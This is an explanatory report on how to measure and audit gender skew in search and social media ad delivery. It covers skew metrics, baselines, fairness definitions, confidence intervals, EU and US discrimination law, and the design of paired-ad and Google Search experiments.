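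Corpus and Koenecke use simulation to account for impressions of unknown gender. They randomly assign a gender to each one, add the results to the labelled impressions and recalculate the male share. They repeat this 1,000 times for each assumption about the unknown group.

One assumption is that 50 per cent of unknown users are male. Another is that they have the same gender mix as the labelled users, who were 55.12 per cent male in the agency's original maximise clicks campaign. This second assumption is simulated in two ways, one of which lets the mix vary around that figure. The last assumption is that 58 per cent of unknown users are male, which is SimilarWeb's estimate for all Google users.

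In the invented campaign above, the overall male share would fall to 0.536 if the unknown group were 50 per cent male, stay at 0.55 if it were 55 per cent male, and rise to 0.559 if it were 58 per cent male. Corpus and Koenecke's estimates likewise changed little under the first two assumptions and showed more skew towards men under the third. They conclude that the labelled users can still provide "directional guidance".

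For the maximise clicks campaign, however, the assumptions guarantee that conclusion. The labelled users were 55 per cent male, and none of the central assumptions makes the unknown group less than half male, so the combined group almost inevitably skews towards men. The simulations do not test the most important possibility, that the unknown group is mostly women. If 40 per cent of the agency's impressions were unlabelled, the overall split would have been even with an unknown group that was 42 per cent male.

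In the agency's other campaign, which bid for conversions, the assumption about unknown users' gender can reverse the skew. The labelled users were 48.6 per cent male. If unknown users were 58 per cent male and made up more than about 15 per cent of impressions, the campaign would have reached more men than women.

The random draws can also make the answer look more precise than it is. If each of the 4,000 unknown impressions in the invented campaign had a 50 per cent chance of coming from a man, about 95 per cent of the simulated male shares would fall between 0.531 and 0.540. That range reflects only the randomness of the draws. It leaves out the far larger uncertainty about whether 50 per cent was the right figure.

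Corpus and Koenecke also try choosing a gender mix for the unknown group that makes the whole audience 50 or 58 per cent male. They point out that the simulated result then matches whatever total they chose. They consider this reasonable only if the people who saw the ad had the same gender mix as everyone eligible to see it, an assumption that skewed delivery puts in doubt.

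## How to calculate skew and choose a baseline

Even if every gender label were correct, an advertiser would still have to decide what to count and what to compare it with. Either choice can reverse the direction of the measured skew.

### Four ways to express a gap

Suppose a campaign has 5,500 impressions from men (M) and 4,500 from women (F), and the advertiser compares this split with a population that is half male.

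| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Male share | M ÷ (M + F) | 0.55 |
| Male-to-female ratio | M ÷ F | 1.22 |
| Difference from baseline | male share − baseline male share | +0.05 |
| Ratio to baseline | male share ÷ baseline male share | 1.10 |

The first two measures contain the same information, but one can make the skew seem larger. For this campaign, "men received 22 per cent more impressions than women" sounds worse than "men received 55 per cent of impressions".

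The difference from baseline can understate a gap when one gender is a small minority. Suppose women make up 10 per cent of the engineers an employer wants to reach, but only 5 per cent of those who see its ad. The difference is five percentage points, the same as in the first campaign, but women's share is now half their baseline instead of nine-tenths of it. The ratio to baseline shows this only if the advertiser calculates it for women (0.5), because the ratio for men is 1.06, which is close to the value for no skew (1).

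Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads uses the term "variance" for the difference from baseline. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta takes the gap between each group's share of delivery and its share of the baseline, ignores the sign, adds the gaps and halves the total. With two genders, the result is the size of the difference. In the example it is 0.05, meaning that 500 of the 10,000 impressions would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. The formula also works for several racial groups at once, but it doesn't show which group received more than its baseline share.

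The settlement required 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions to have a gender variance of no more than 0.10, and 84.5 per cent to have a variance of no more than 0.05. The state agency's maximise clicks campaign, at 55.1 per cent male against a baseline of 50, would have met the first threshold and narrowly missed the second. But these targets apply to Meta's housing ads as a whole and are not a legal limit for any single campaign.

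Imana and colleagues also point out that the targets give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. An advertiser with many campaigns can make the same mistake. If nine small campaigns are balanced and one huge campaign is 65 per cent male, then 90 per cent of the campaigns are balanced even though most of the impressions came from the skewed one.

### What to count

The same formulas work for other outcomes. The table below adds some to the first campaign, again with invented figures.

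| Outcome | Men | Women | Male share | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 3,500 | 2,500 | 0.583 | Who had a chance to learn about the offer |
| Impressions | 5,500 | 4,500 | 0.550 | Who received the showings, including repeats |
| Clicks | 275 | 270 | 0.505 | Who followed the ad to the website |
| Spend | $275 | $297 | 0.481 | Whose clicks the budget paid for |
| Conversions | 22 | 27 | 0.449 | Who did what the advertiser wanted |

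The campaign skews towards men when measured by people reached and towards women when measured by conversions. Both figures are correct, but an advertiser who chooses the outcome after seeing the results can report a skew towards either gender.

The number of people reached is the best measure of access to information, because a second impression adds less than the first. In this example, each woman saw the ad 1.8 times on average and each man about 1.6 times, so impressions understate the gap. A platform could even balance impressions by showing the ad repeatedly to the same few women. If 5,000 men saw an ad once each and 1,000 women saw it five times each, men would account for half the impressions but 83 per cent of the people reached. Imana and colleagues raise this possibility as one of their main objections to the Meta settlement. Google's gender reports for search do not appear to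 include people reached, so most search advertisers have to use impressions.

Clicks and conversions depend on both who sees the ad and how they respond. They suit an advertiser who cares mainly about who ends up with a grant or a job. They are less useful for judging delivery, because a strong response from women can hide that few of them saw the ad.

Spend shows how the budget was divided, but equal spend does not guarantee equal delivery. When Corpus and Koenecke ran separate maximise clicks campaigns for men and women, men accounted for 49.9 per cent of the spend but 52.2 per cent of the impressions. Those figures imply that a thousand impressions cost about 10 per cent more for women. In the original campaign, impressions cost slightly more for men, who accounted for 56.3 per cent of spend and 55 per cent of impressions, because men clicked more often.

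### What to compare it with

The baseline determines which causes of a gap count as skew. The table compares the campaign's male share of 0.55 with four baselines.

| Baseline | Male share of baseline | Difference | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State population | 0.50 | +0.05 | Towards men |
| Searches that matched the keywords (invented) | 0.54 | +0.01 | Slightly towards men |
| All Google users, as estimated by SimilarWeb | 0.58 | −0.03 | Towards women |
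| US business owners | up to 0.61 | −0.06 | Towards women |

The general population is a suitable baseline for an advertiser with a duty to reach everybody, such as a government agency. Measured this way, the skew includes both women who never searched and women who searched but didn't see the ad because the agency lost the auction. The agency has failed to reach both groups, though the platform may not be at fault.

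A baseline of platform users shows whether an ad reached the people available on that platform. SimilarWeb's estimate covers all of Google, so it is weak evidence that a particular campaign leaned towards women. If the estimate were accurate, the agency might do better to spend some of its budget elsewhere than to call the campaign balanced.

Meta's settlement narrows this baseline to people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and weights them by how many ads they saw. Suppose equal numbers of men and women qualify, but each man saw 40 ads and each woman saw 60. The baseline male share is then 0.40, so an ad with a male share of 0.50 counts as skewed towards men. This weighting makes sense for checking how the platform distributes ads, because it had more chances to show the ad to women, but makes less sense if each person should have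 the same chance of hearing about a flat.

In search, the closest equivalent is the set of searches that matched the advertiser's keywords. This baseline removes the effect of who searches and leaves the effect of ranking and bidding. However, Google does not appear to publish the gender mix of these searches, and the mix depends on which keywords the advertiser chose. An advertiser who chose keywords that mostly men use would get a mostly male baseline, so an ad that few women saw would look balanced.

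The last kind of baseline is the people who are qualified for an offer or interested in it. This seems reasonable for a job that requires a licence, but the gender mix of qualified people is often unknown. Auditors sometimes avoid this problem by comparing ads for two jobs that need the same qualifications.

Existing business owners would be a poor baseline for the state agency. Women owned 39 per cent of US businesses, so the male share could be as high as 0.61, depending on how many of the rest had joint owners. With that baseline, the agency could show its ads mostly to men indefinitely and the result would count as balanced. The baseline would also leave out the ads' intended audience, people who had yet to start a business.

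Corpus and Koenecke suggest that advertisers could also ask the communities they serve what a fair distribution would be. Whatever the baseline, it is best to write it down before looking at the results.

### When men and women respond at different rates

If men are more likely to click, it is not obvious that they should receive only half the impressions. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, compare several definitions of fairness for this situation. Three of them matter most here:

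- Statistical parity: the ad reaches the same proportion of men and women.
- Equality of opportunity: among people who would click if they saw the ad, the same proportion of men and women see it.
- Predictive parity: men and women who see the ad click on it at the same rate.

The invented example below shows how they can conflict. Men and women make equal numbers of searches, but more men would click.

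| | Original: men | Original: women | Equal impressions: men | Equal impressions: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would click if shown the ad | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Impressions | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Clicks | 240 | 160 | 225 | 170 |
| Share of searches that show the ad | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of would-be clickers who see it | 80% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
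| Click-through rate | 8% | 8% | 9% | 6.8% |

The original campaign has a male share of 0.60. It fails statistical parity but meets the other two definitions. With equal impressions, the campaign meets statistical parity but fails the other two, and total clicks fall from 400 to 395.

Baumann and colleagues measured such trade-offs in a simulation with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. For each person, a platform either showed an important ad, such as one for a job, or used the space for something else. Without a fairness rule, it showed the ad whenever the expected income from a click was higher than the value of the alternative.

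In one scenario, men would click 4.8 per cent of the time on average and women less often, down to 0.5 per cent. At the lowest rate for women, statistical parity cost the platform about 4 per cent of its income from the auctions in which the ad competed. Predictive parity cost about 0.01 per cent, and equality of opportunity also cost very little. The platform was already choosing the people most likely to click, so it had to change very little to satisfy those two definitions.

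In another scenario, men and women were equally likely to click, but other advertisers paid more to reach women. Meeting any one definition then met all of them, at the same cost. The definitions therefore conflict when men and women respond differently, but not when the only difference is how much other advertisers pay to reach them.

The simulation assumes that the platform predicts clicks accurately, and it leaves out the details of real auctions, so its percentages are not forecasts for Google Search. The conflict between definitions would still arise there, because it follows from arithmetic.

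The simulation also shows why an advertiser should report totals alongside the male share. When other advertisers paid much more to reach women, the platform's cheapest way to reach parity was to show the important ad to fewer men and no more women, which philosophers call levelling down. In the campaign with 5,500 impressions for men and 4,500 for women, cutting the men's total to 4,500 would bring the male share to 0.50 without showing the ad to any more women. Keeping the total number of impressions constant prevented this in the simulation but cost the platform more.

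Men clicked more often than women in the agency's maximise clicks campaign. If each additional viewer is less likely to click than the last, achieving predictive parity would mean showing the ad to even more men, until their average click rate fell to match women's. An agency worried about reaching too few women would probably not accept that.

A broader objection to both response-based definitions is that people's responses may reflect past exclusion. Women who have rarely seen business finance offered to people like them may be less likely to click on an ad for it. Software that learns from those clicks will then show them fewer such ads, and a fairness test based on clicks will not detect the problem. But a low response may also reflect a real lack of interest, in which case equal impressions waste money, and click data alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

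The purpose of the ad is a better guide to choosing a baseline. For a public programme meant to widen access, a weak response from the excluded group is part of the problem and should not lower that group's target. Baumann and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public broadly supports putting fairness ahead of efficiency in ad delivery.

Statistical parity is also more practical to measure than equality of opportunity. An advertiser can calculate it from impressions and a baseline, and can compare click-through rates from the campaign's report. But the advertiser cannot check equality of opportunity, because nobody knows which of the people who never saw the ad would have clicked on it.

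### How much of the gap could be chance

A campaign's male share would vary somewhat by chance even if nothing about the delivery changed. A 99 per cent confidence interval gives a range for the underlying share, using a method that captures the true value 99 times in 100 if its assumptions hold. The usual formula is:

male share ± 2.576 × √(male share × female share ÷ number of labelled impressions)

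With a male share of 0.55 and 10,000 impressions, the interval runs from 0.537 to 0.563, which excludes an even split. With 400 impressions, the interval is five times wider, from 0.486 to 0.614, and includes an even split.

This formula is unreliable with small numbers of impressions or extreme shares. If an ad had ten impressions, all from men, it would give an interval from 1.0 to 1.0, even though ten impressions are too few to show that women never see the ad. The Agresti-Coull correction fixes this by adding imaginary impressions before applying the formula, about 3.3 each for men and women for a 99 per cent interval. The interval for the ten impressions then runs from about 0.55 to 1. With 400 impressions or more, the correction makes almost no difference.

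Corpus and Koenecke use the correction, and Ali and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their Facebook study without having to change any conclusions.

Both methods treat each impression as an independent observation. That is wrong when the same person sees the ad repeatedly, because every repeat has the same gender. If 2,500 people each saw an ad four times, the campaign would have 10,000 impressions but only 2,500 independent observations. The interval around 0.55 would be 0.524 to 0.576, twice as wide as the formula gives. A few heavy searchers, such as an employee who keeps checking the ad, would widen it further.

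Repeats probably don't explain the skew in the agency's maximise clicks campaign. The campaign's published interval, 0.548 to 0.554, implies well over 100,000 labelled impressions. Each person would have had to see the ad at least 200 times for repeats to widen the interval enough to include 0.50.

An advertiser who cannot count people can calculate the male share for each week and see how much it varies. The variation also reflects other changes, such as a rival starting a campaign. But checking many weeks separately produces false alarms. Over 31 weeks, the length of the agency's original campaigns, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one 99 per cent interval will exclude 0.50 even if the true share is 0.50 throughout.

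Dollars of spend are not independent observations. An advertiser who treated them as independent could make the confidence interval ten times narrower by counting cents instead.

Corpus and Koenecke follow earlier research in treating delivery as equal if the 99 per cent interval includes 0.50. Small campaigns pass this test too easily. The campaign with 400 impressions would count as balanced, though its true male share could be as high as 0.61. The test is also too strict for very large campaigns. With a million impressions, a male share of 0.503 would fail because the interval would run from 0.502 to 0.504, yet few advertisers would change anything over a gap of 0.3 percentage points.

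The agency's second campaign, which bid for conversions, is a borderline case. Its overall interval was 0.480 to 0.491, so by this rule it leaned towards women, but the gap was only 1.4 percentage points. Its weekly figures moved in both directions, and Corpus and Koenecke describe it as having no consistent skew.

It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter. An advertiser might accept any male share between 0.48 and 0.52 and call a campaign balanced only if the whole interval falls inside that range. This would take at least 4,100 labelled impressions, even if the measured share were exactly 0.50. Conversions are usually too scarce for such a test. In the example with 22 conversions from men and 27 from women, the corrected interval runs from 0.28 to 0.63.

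None of these intervals accounts for wrong gender labels, users of unknown gender or an inaccurate baseline. If the baseline could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.58, collecting more impressions will not show whether a measured share of 0.55 is above it.

### When skew becomes a legal matter

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex, for example by excluding women from the audience for a job ad. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Delivery skew under neutral targeting fits disparate impact more naturally, although a platform that used gender to decide who saw a job ad could face a disparate treatment claim.

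A gap in impressions is only the start of a disparate impact case. In employment, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

The main US action on ad delivery, the Justice Department's housing case against Meta, ended in the 2022 settlement, so no court decided whether skewed delivery by itself broke the law. Federal policy has since moved away from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order did not repeal any statute, so private claimants could still sue over disparate impact in employment, where Congress had written it into law in 1991, and in housing, where the Supreme Court accepted it in 2015.

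European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In an example from Lütz (2026), *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, a company that hires only male developers discriminates directly, while one that hires only developers at least 1.75 metres tall discriminates indirectly, because the rule excludes more women than men. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if the rule has a legitimate aim and is a proportionate way to achieve it. Under the EU directive on equal treatment at work, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. This matters for advertising because only the platform can see its auctions.

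The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this reasoning to Facebook on 18 February 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had posted real job ads in several countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 per cent for jobs such as preschool teacher. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm.

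The Institute held that these results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, as the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The choice of baseline matters here too, because most mechanics are men. A comparison with existing mechanics might have shown little skew, but the Institute was concerned that the algorithm would reinforce that imbalance.

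On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about Facebook job ads. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Both decisions carry weight as interpretations of equality law, but neither has the force of a court judgment.

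Neither decision concerns search, and there appears to be no published ruling that a search engine discriminated by gender in delivering ads. The Dutch reasoning could extend to search engines, since the Institute treated showing job ads to users as a service covered by equality law. But Google could reply that more men had searched for the job, a defense Meta could not use in the same way. A claimant would probably need evidence about who made the searches, or a court willing to make Google produce it.

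The EU's AI Act may eventually make such evidence easier to obtain. It classifies AI systems that place targeted job ads as high-risk, and doesn't limit this to social media. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and keep records. According to Lütz, the European Parliament voted in March 2026 for these requirements to apply from 2 December 2027, but still had to negotiate with member states. Ads for business grants, like the state agency's, would not be covered because they are not job ads.

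## How to find out what caused a skew

Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the skew in the state agency's two campaigns, even though the campaigns ran over the same 31 weeks in 2024 and differed only in their bidding goal.

| | Maximise clicks | Maximise conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Male share of impressions | 0.550 | 0.486 |
| 99 per cent interval | 0.548 to 0.554 | 0.480 to 0.491 |
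| Labelled impressions (estimated) | 180,000 | 55,000 |
| Weekly pattern | Consistently towards men | No consistent direction |
| Response | Men had the higher click-through rate | Women had marginally more conversions per impression |

The impression counts are estimates that assume the published intervals come from the usual formula. With samples this large, even a gap of less than 0.01 between the campaigns would be statistically significant. The actual gap was 0.064, so chance does not explain it.

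### Weekly results and the overall result

Under maximise conversions, the weekly male share was sometimes above 0.5 and sometimes below it, but the interval for the whole campaign lies entirely below 0.5. These findings can both be right, because an estimate from one week's data is much less precise than one from 31 weeks' data.

The campaign had about 1,800 labelled impressions a week, which gives a weekly interval of roughly 0.03 on either side. If the underlying male share was 0.486 throughout, chance alone would push the measured share above 0.5 in about one week in eight, and only about one weekly interval in twelve would exclude 0.5. The weekly chart would show no clear pattern, even though the campaign leaned slightly towards women the whole time.

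The maximise clicks campaign had a larger skew and about three times as many impressions. Its weekly intervals extended only about 0.017 on either side, so a male share of 0.55 would be detectable almost every week. Its skew therefore looked more consistent partly because it had more data.

An advertiser can check whether weekly changes in the male share of impressions are more than noise. With 1,800 impressions a week, chance alone would give the weekly shares a standard deviation of about 0.012. If the actual standard deviation were 0.03, delivery probably changed during the campaign, perhaps because different people were searching. The overall share would still be a correct average for the campaign, but its narrow interval would understate the uncertainty about the next month's share.

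### Were men's extra clicks enough?

Corpus and Koenecke suggest that maximising clicks favoured men because men clicked more often, the mechanism described earlier. By the same reasoning, maximising conversions should favour women. They say they did not observe this, presumably because the weekly results were mixed, but the overall share leans slightly towards women.

The published figures can be used to check roughly whether the difference in clicks was large enough. Men's share of spend was slightly larger than their share of impressions, which implies that impressions shown to men cost about 5 per cent more than those shown to women. If a click cost the same from either gender, men's click-through rate was about 5 per cent higher than women's.

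In the simplest auctions described earlier, where rivals' prices start at zero and are spread evenly, a 5 per cent advantage would produce a male share of only 0.513. The spend figure is uncertain, so the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to about 11 per cent, but even 11 per cent would raise the share only to 0.526. Response rates could explain the whole skew only if the auctions were much closer than these. Otherwise something else, such as more men searching, contributed.

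The agency's reports cannot show which of these is right. They leave out the auctions the ad lost and the gender mix of the people who searched. The click-through rates cover only people who saw the ad, and the software helped choose those people.

The comparison between the campaigns also has a weakness. Searches were not randomly assigned to them, so the campaigns may have reached different searchers from the start.

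### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers studying Facebook have dealt with this problem by running paired ads, which compete for the same audience at the same time and differ in only one respect. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on such tests for their 2019 study.

When Ali and colleagues changed only the daily budget, the audience ranged from over 55 per cent male at the lowest budgets to under 45 per cent male at the highest. They then fixed the budget and built up two ads piece by piece, a bodybuilding ad linking to a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics ad linking to a women's magazine. With blank images and no text, the audiences were 48 per cent male for the bodybuilding ad and 40 per cent for the cosmetics ad. Adding text and headlines made little difference, but adding the pictures changed the figures to 91 and 5 per cent.

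To test whether Facebook had learned the skew from men and women responding differently to the pictures, the researchers ran both complete ads for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, though men's and women's click-through rates had barely changed. Facebook's software must therefore have reassessed the ads from their content rather than from users' responses.

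After these tests, a platform can still argue that an ad for lumberjacks reaches mostly men because more men are qualified for the job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this argument by pairing vacancies that needed similar qualifications at employers with different workforces.

| Job | Employer or sector with fewer women | Employer or sector with more women |
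|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% women | Instacart: more than 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Car dealerships: 17.9% | Jewellery shops: 62% |

If qualifications determined delivery, both ads in a pair would reach the same proportion of women. In February 2021, Imana and colleagues ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a budget of $50 per ad. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew, and women made up a larger share of the audience for the ad from the employer or sector that already had more women.

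On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and only barely. Nine tests at the 95 per cent level have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one such result even if no skew exists. However, the LinkedIn samples were small. In one run, women received 49 per cent of the impressions for Domino's and 54 per cent of those for Instacart. That gap of about five points is in the direction the researchers were looking for, but it would have needed to be about 6.5 points to be significant. The LinkedIn results therefore rule out a skew as large as Facebook's, but not a modest one.

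LinkedIn also doesn't report impressions by gender. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to target men in half the state's counties and women in the other half, so a viewer's county revealed their gender. LinkedIn hid the location of small groups of viewers, which left 31 to 44 per cent of impressions unclassified in the runs with a published breakdown.

Imana and colleagues' most relevant result for the state agency comes from repeating the Facebook ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible, instead of getting conversions. The gender gap between paired ads narrowed but was still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. This suggests that on Facebook the conversion goal added to a skew that was already there. The two sets of ads ran at different times, though, so the comparison between goals is weaker than the comparison within each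 pair.

Imana and colleagues note that, before this audit, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had reproduced Ali and colleagues' Facebook results with European users. According to Corpus and Koenecke, Imana's team later used paired ads for colleges and found that ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users. The 2021 figures may no longer describe job ads on Facebook, because Meta has since extended the system it built for housing ads, under its settlement with the Justice Department, to job ads. Wu's 2025 experiments on Google's Display Network found no consistent effect from the gender implied by an image.

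### Simulated users

Another approach is to imitate the people who see the ads. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built AdFisher, a tool that controls large numbers of web browsers. In May 2014 they used it to run 1,000 browsers in groups of ten. Half had their gender set to female on Google's Ad Settings page and half to male. All the browsers visited the same 100 employment websites, then recorded the ads Google supplied to the *Times of India* website.

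The browsers behaved identically, so a systematic difference in their ads had to come from the gender setting. The researchers trained a program on 900 browsers, and it predicted the gender setting of the other 100 from their ads with 93 per cent accuracy. They then shuffled the gender labels within each group a million times to see how often chance would produce such a result. The result remained highly significant after they corrected for their other tests.

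The ads that best identified the male browsers came from a career coaching service and promoted jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all to male browsers, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant. Of the five experiments on gender, only the May experiment that included visits to job sites gave a significant result. A single advertiser's campaign can evidently produce a large skew and then almost disappear, so one simulated test is a poor guide to how a platform usually behaves.

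Datta and colleagues also could not say who was responsible. The coaching service might have targeted men, other advertisers might have outbid it for women, or Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click. Unlike Ali and colleagues, they had not placed the ads, so they did not know the targeting or the bids.

### What changes in search

On Facebook, a researcher can upload a list with equal numbers of men and women and show ads only to the people on it. Google has a similar feature called Customer Match, but a balanced list does not guarantee that men and women will search equally often. If the men search for business grants twice as often as the women, they create twice as many chances to show the ad.

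Running a pair of ads that compete on the same searches helps separate the effect of who is searching from other causes of a skew. Both ads face the same searchers, so a difference in skew between them reflects something else. But the researcher needs a way to divide the searches at random, since Google will not normally show both ads from one advertiser on the same page. The method also measures only the difference between the two ads, so if Google favoured men equally for both, it would not detect this.

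With simulated browsers, a researcher can enter the same query from a "male" and a "female" browser at the same moment, which removes any difference in who searches and how they word it. But a new browser has no past searches, purchases or visits to the advertiser's website. Researchers can use it to test whether Google uses the gender setting, but not whether Google's software favours men through signals such as device or browsing history. Finding no difference would therefore be only weak evidence that real men and women see the same ads. Most platforms also prohibit experimental accounts, according to Imana and colleagues.

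Advertisers can also use the platforms' own testing tools, but researchers have criticised these heavily. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the tools can show each version of an ad to a different mix of people, because the platform keeps optimising delivery during the test. This is called divergent delivery. If version A gets more clicks than version B, it may be the better ad, or the platform may have shown it to a more receptive audience.

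Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used these A/B testing tools. Most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments, and their findings were described as causal.

The size of the problem depends on the settings. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Meta, examined 181,890 tests on the company's platforms. They compared the people who saw each version on 86 characteristics, including gender. In 22 per cent of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For gender, in a roughly balanced audience, 0.2 standard deviations is a gap of about ten percentage points.

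Many of those tests compared campaigns with different budgets or target audiences. Among tests where both versions had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding settings, the figure was 14.4 per cent for conversion campaigns and 5.1 per cent for awareness campaigns. This fits what Imana and colleagues found with paired job ads, where the audiences diverged more when the software was set to search harder for people likely to act.

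An advertiser can find out what causes a gender skew by measuring divergent delivery, even though it is a flaw in a test of which ad is more persuasive. Meta's tool randomly assigns each person a version they are eligible to see, and Meta's delivery software then chooses which eligible people see it. Random assignment makes the two eligible groups alike, apart from chance differences. If one version then reaches more men, the difference between the versions caused the skew.

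The same distinction affects which precautions to copy. *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, a social media experiment from September 2026, illustrates current practice.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* gave each version of its ad the same budget, launched all the versions together, tried to show each person only one, and spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the target area. Equal budgets and simultaneous launches also suit a study of skew, but reaching nearly everyone does not, because the delivery of an ad that wins almost every auction can't skew much towards either gender.

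### A test for a search campaign

Google's custom experiment tool can provide the random assignment that the agency's campaigns lacked. According to Google's *Set up a custom experiment*, an advertiser can duplicate a Search campaign, change the duplicate and divide the traffic and budget between the two versions. Google recommends an even split. Advertisers can use the tool to compare bidding methods. A Google marketing sheet describes how the travel company Trip.com tested target CPA against Enhanced CPC with a 50 per cent split.

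To find out whether the bidding goal causes a skew, the advertiser can run an experiment with two arms, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise conversions. Both arms should have the same keywords, ad text, locations, schedule, budget and other settings. It is safest to use exact match and turn off AI Max and search partners, so that both arms draw on the same kinds of search. Google warns that changing either arm during the experiment can make the results harder to interpret.

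The advertiser must also choose how Google assigns people to the arms. A cookie-based split keeps each user in one arm, while a search-based split reassigns the user at every search. The search-based split may produce a significant result sooner, but someone who has clicked on the ad in one arm may behave differently when they see it in the other. Google recommends the cookie-based split, which comes closer to showing what would happen if the whole campaign used one goal. However, a person who searches on a phone and a laptop could still end up in both arms.

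An established campaign has a record of past results that a new copy lacks. A fairer test would start with a new campaign and launch both arms on the same day. Even then, each arm may influence the other, because Google's software learns from results across the advertiser's account. That would probably make their audiences more alike and the measured effect too small.

### How long to let the software learn

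Early results should not count, because bids can be unstable while the software adjusts. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* says that a new strategy, a changed setting or an added keyword can each trigger a learning period. The length of this period depends partly on how many conversions the campaign gets and how long people take to convert after clicking.

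Google calls the time from click to conversion a conversion cycle. The software can take two or three cycles to adjust to some changes, according to Google's *Allow a bid or budget strategy time to learn*. If customers usually take ten days to buy, the adjustment can take up to a month. For the state agency, a conversion was a second click on its website, which probably came within minutes, so three cycles could pass in a morning, long before the software had any weekend data.

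A campaign like the agency's could instead discard the first two full weeks in both arms. The advertiser should choose this period before the test starts. Waiting for the "Learning" label to disappear is less reliable, because Google says its algorithms continue to learn afterwards. The label could also disappear earlier in one arm than the other, so the advertiser would be comparing different weeks.

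### How many impressions the test needs

The number of impressions depends on the smallest gap in male share that the advertiser wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the male shares in the two arms, a standard formula is:

labelled impressions per arm = 14.9 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 14.9 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the 99 per cent significance level. When both shares are close to one half, the part in square brackets is about 0.5.

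The table assumes that each arm gets 1,800 labelled impressions a week, the same number as the agency's maximise conversions campaign. The last column shows the time needed if each person sees the ad twice, since the second impression adds no new information about gender.

| Gap in male share | Labelled impressions per arm | Weeks, one impression each | Weeks, two impressions each |
|---|---|---|---|
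| 0.05 | 3,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | 8,300 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 18,600 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| 0.01 | 74,400 | 41 | 83 |

Detecting a gap as large as the agency's, 0.064, would take only about 1,800 labelled impressions per arm, or a week's delivery after the learning period. Running the test for at least four weeks would still be sensible, in case one of them was unusual. At $65 a day per arm, six weeks including the learning period would cost about $5,500, which the agency could have afforded. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take most of a year, and few advertisers would change their bidding over a difference that small.

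The advertiser should decide on the sample size in advance and run the test until it reaches that size. Someone who checks the result every day and stops as soon as it becomes significant will too often find skew where there is none.

Running two identical arms first would show whether the tool works as expected. If both arms used maximise clicks and their male shares still differed by 0.03, the advertiser would know not to trust a gap of that size in the real test.

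### Separating the remaining causes

A significant gap would show that the choice of goal changes who sees the ad, but not which arm is closer to the gender mix of the searchers or why men's and women's auctions turned out differently. Further tests can help answer these questions, but Google allows only one experiment per campaign at a time.

| What to vary | What stays the same | What a change in male share would mean |
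|---|---|---|
| Bidding goal | Searchers, rivals, ad text | The goal affects the skew |
| Ad text | Searchers, rivals, goal | Predicted or actual responses to the ad affect the skew |
| Maximum bid | Searchers, rivals, ad text, goal | The auctions affect the skew |

The test of ad text applies Ali and colleagues' method to search. If a headline about "funding" reached more men than one about "support", rivals' bids could not explain the difference, because both headlines would face the same rivals. On Facebook, text had little effect compared with pictures. The agency's search ads had no pictures, so it is hard to predict how much their text would matter.

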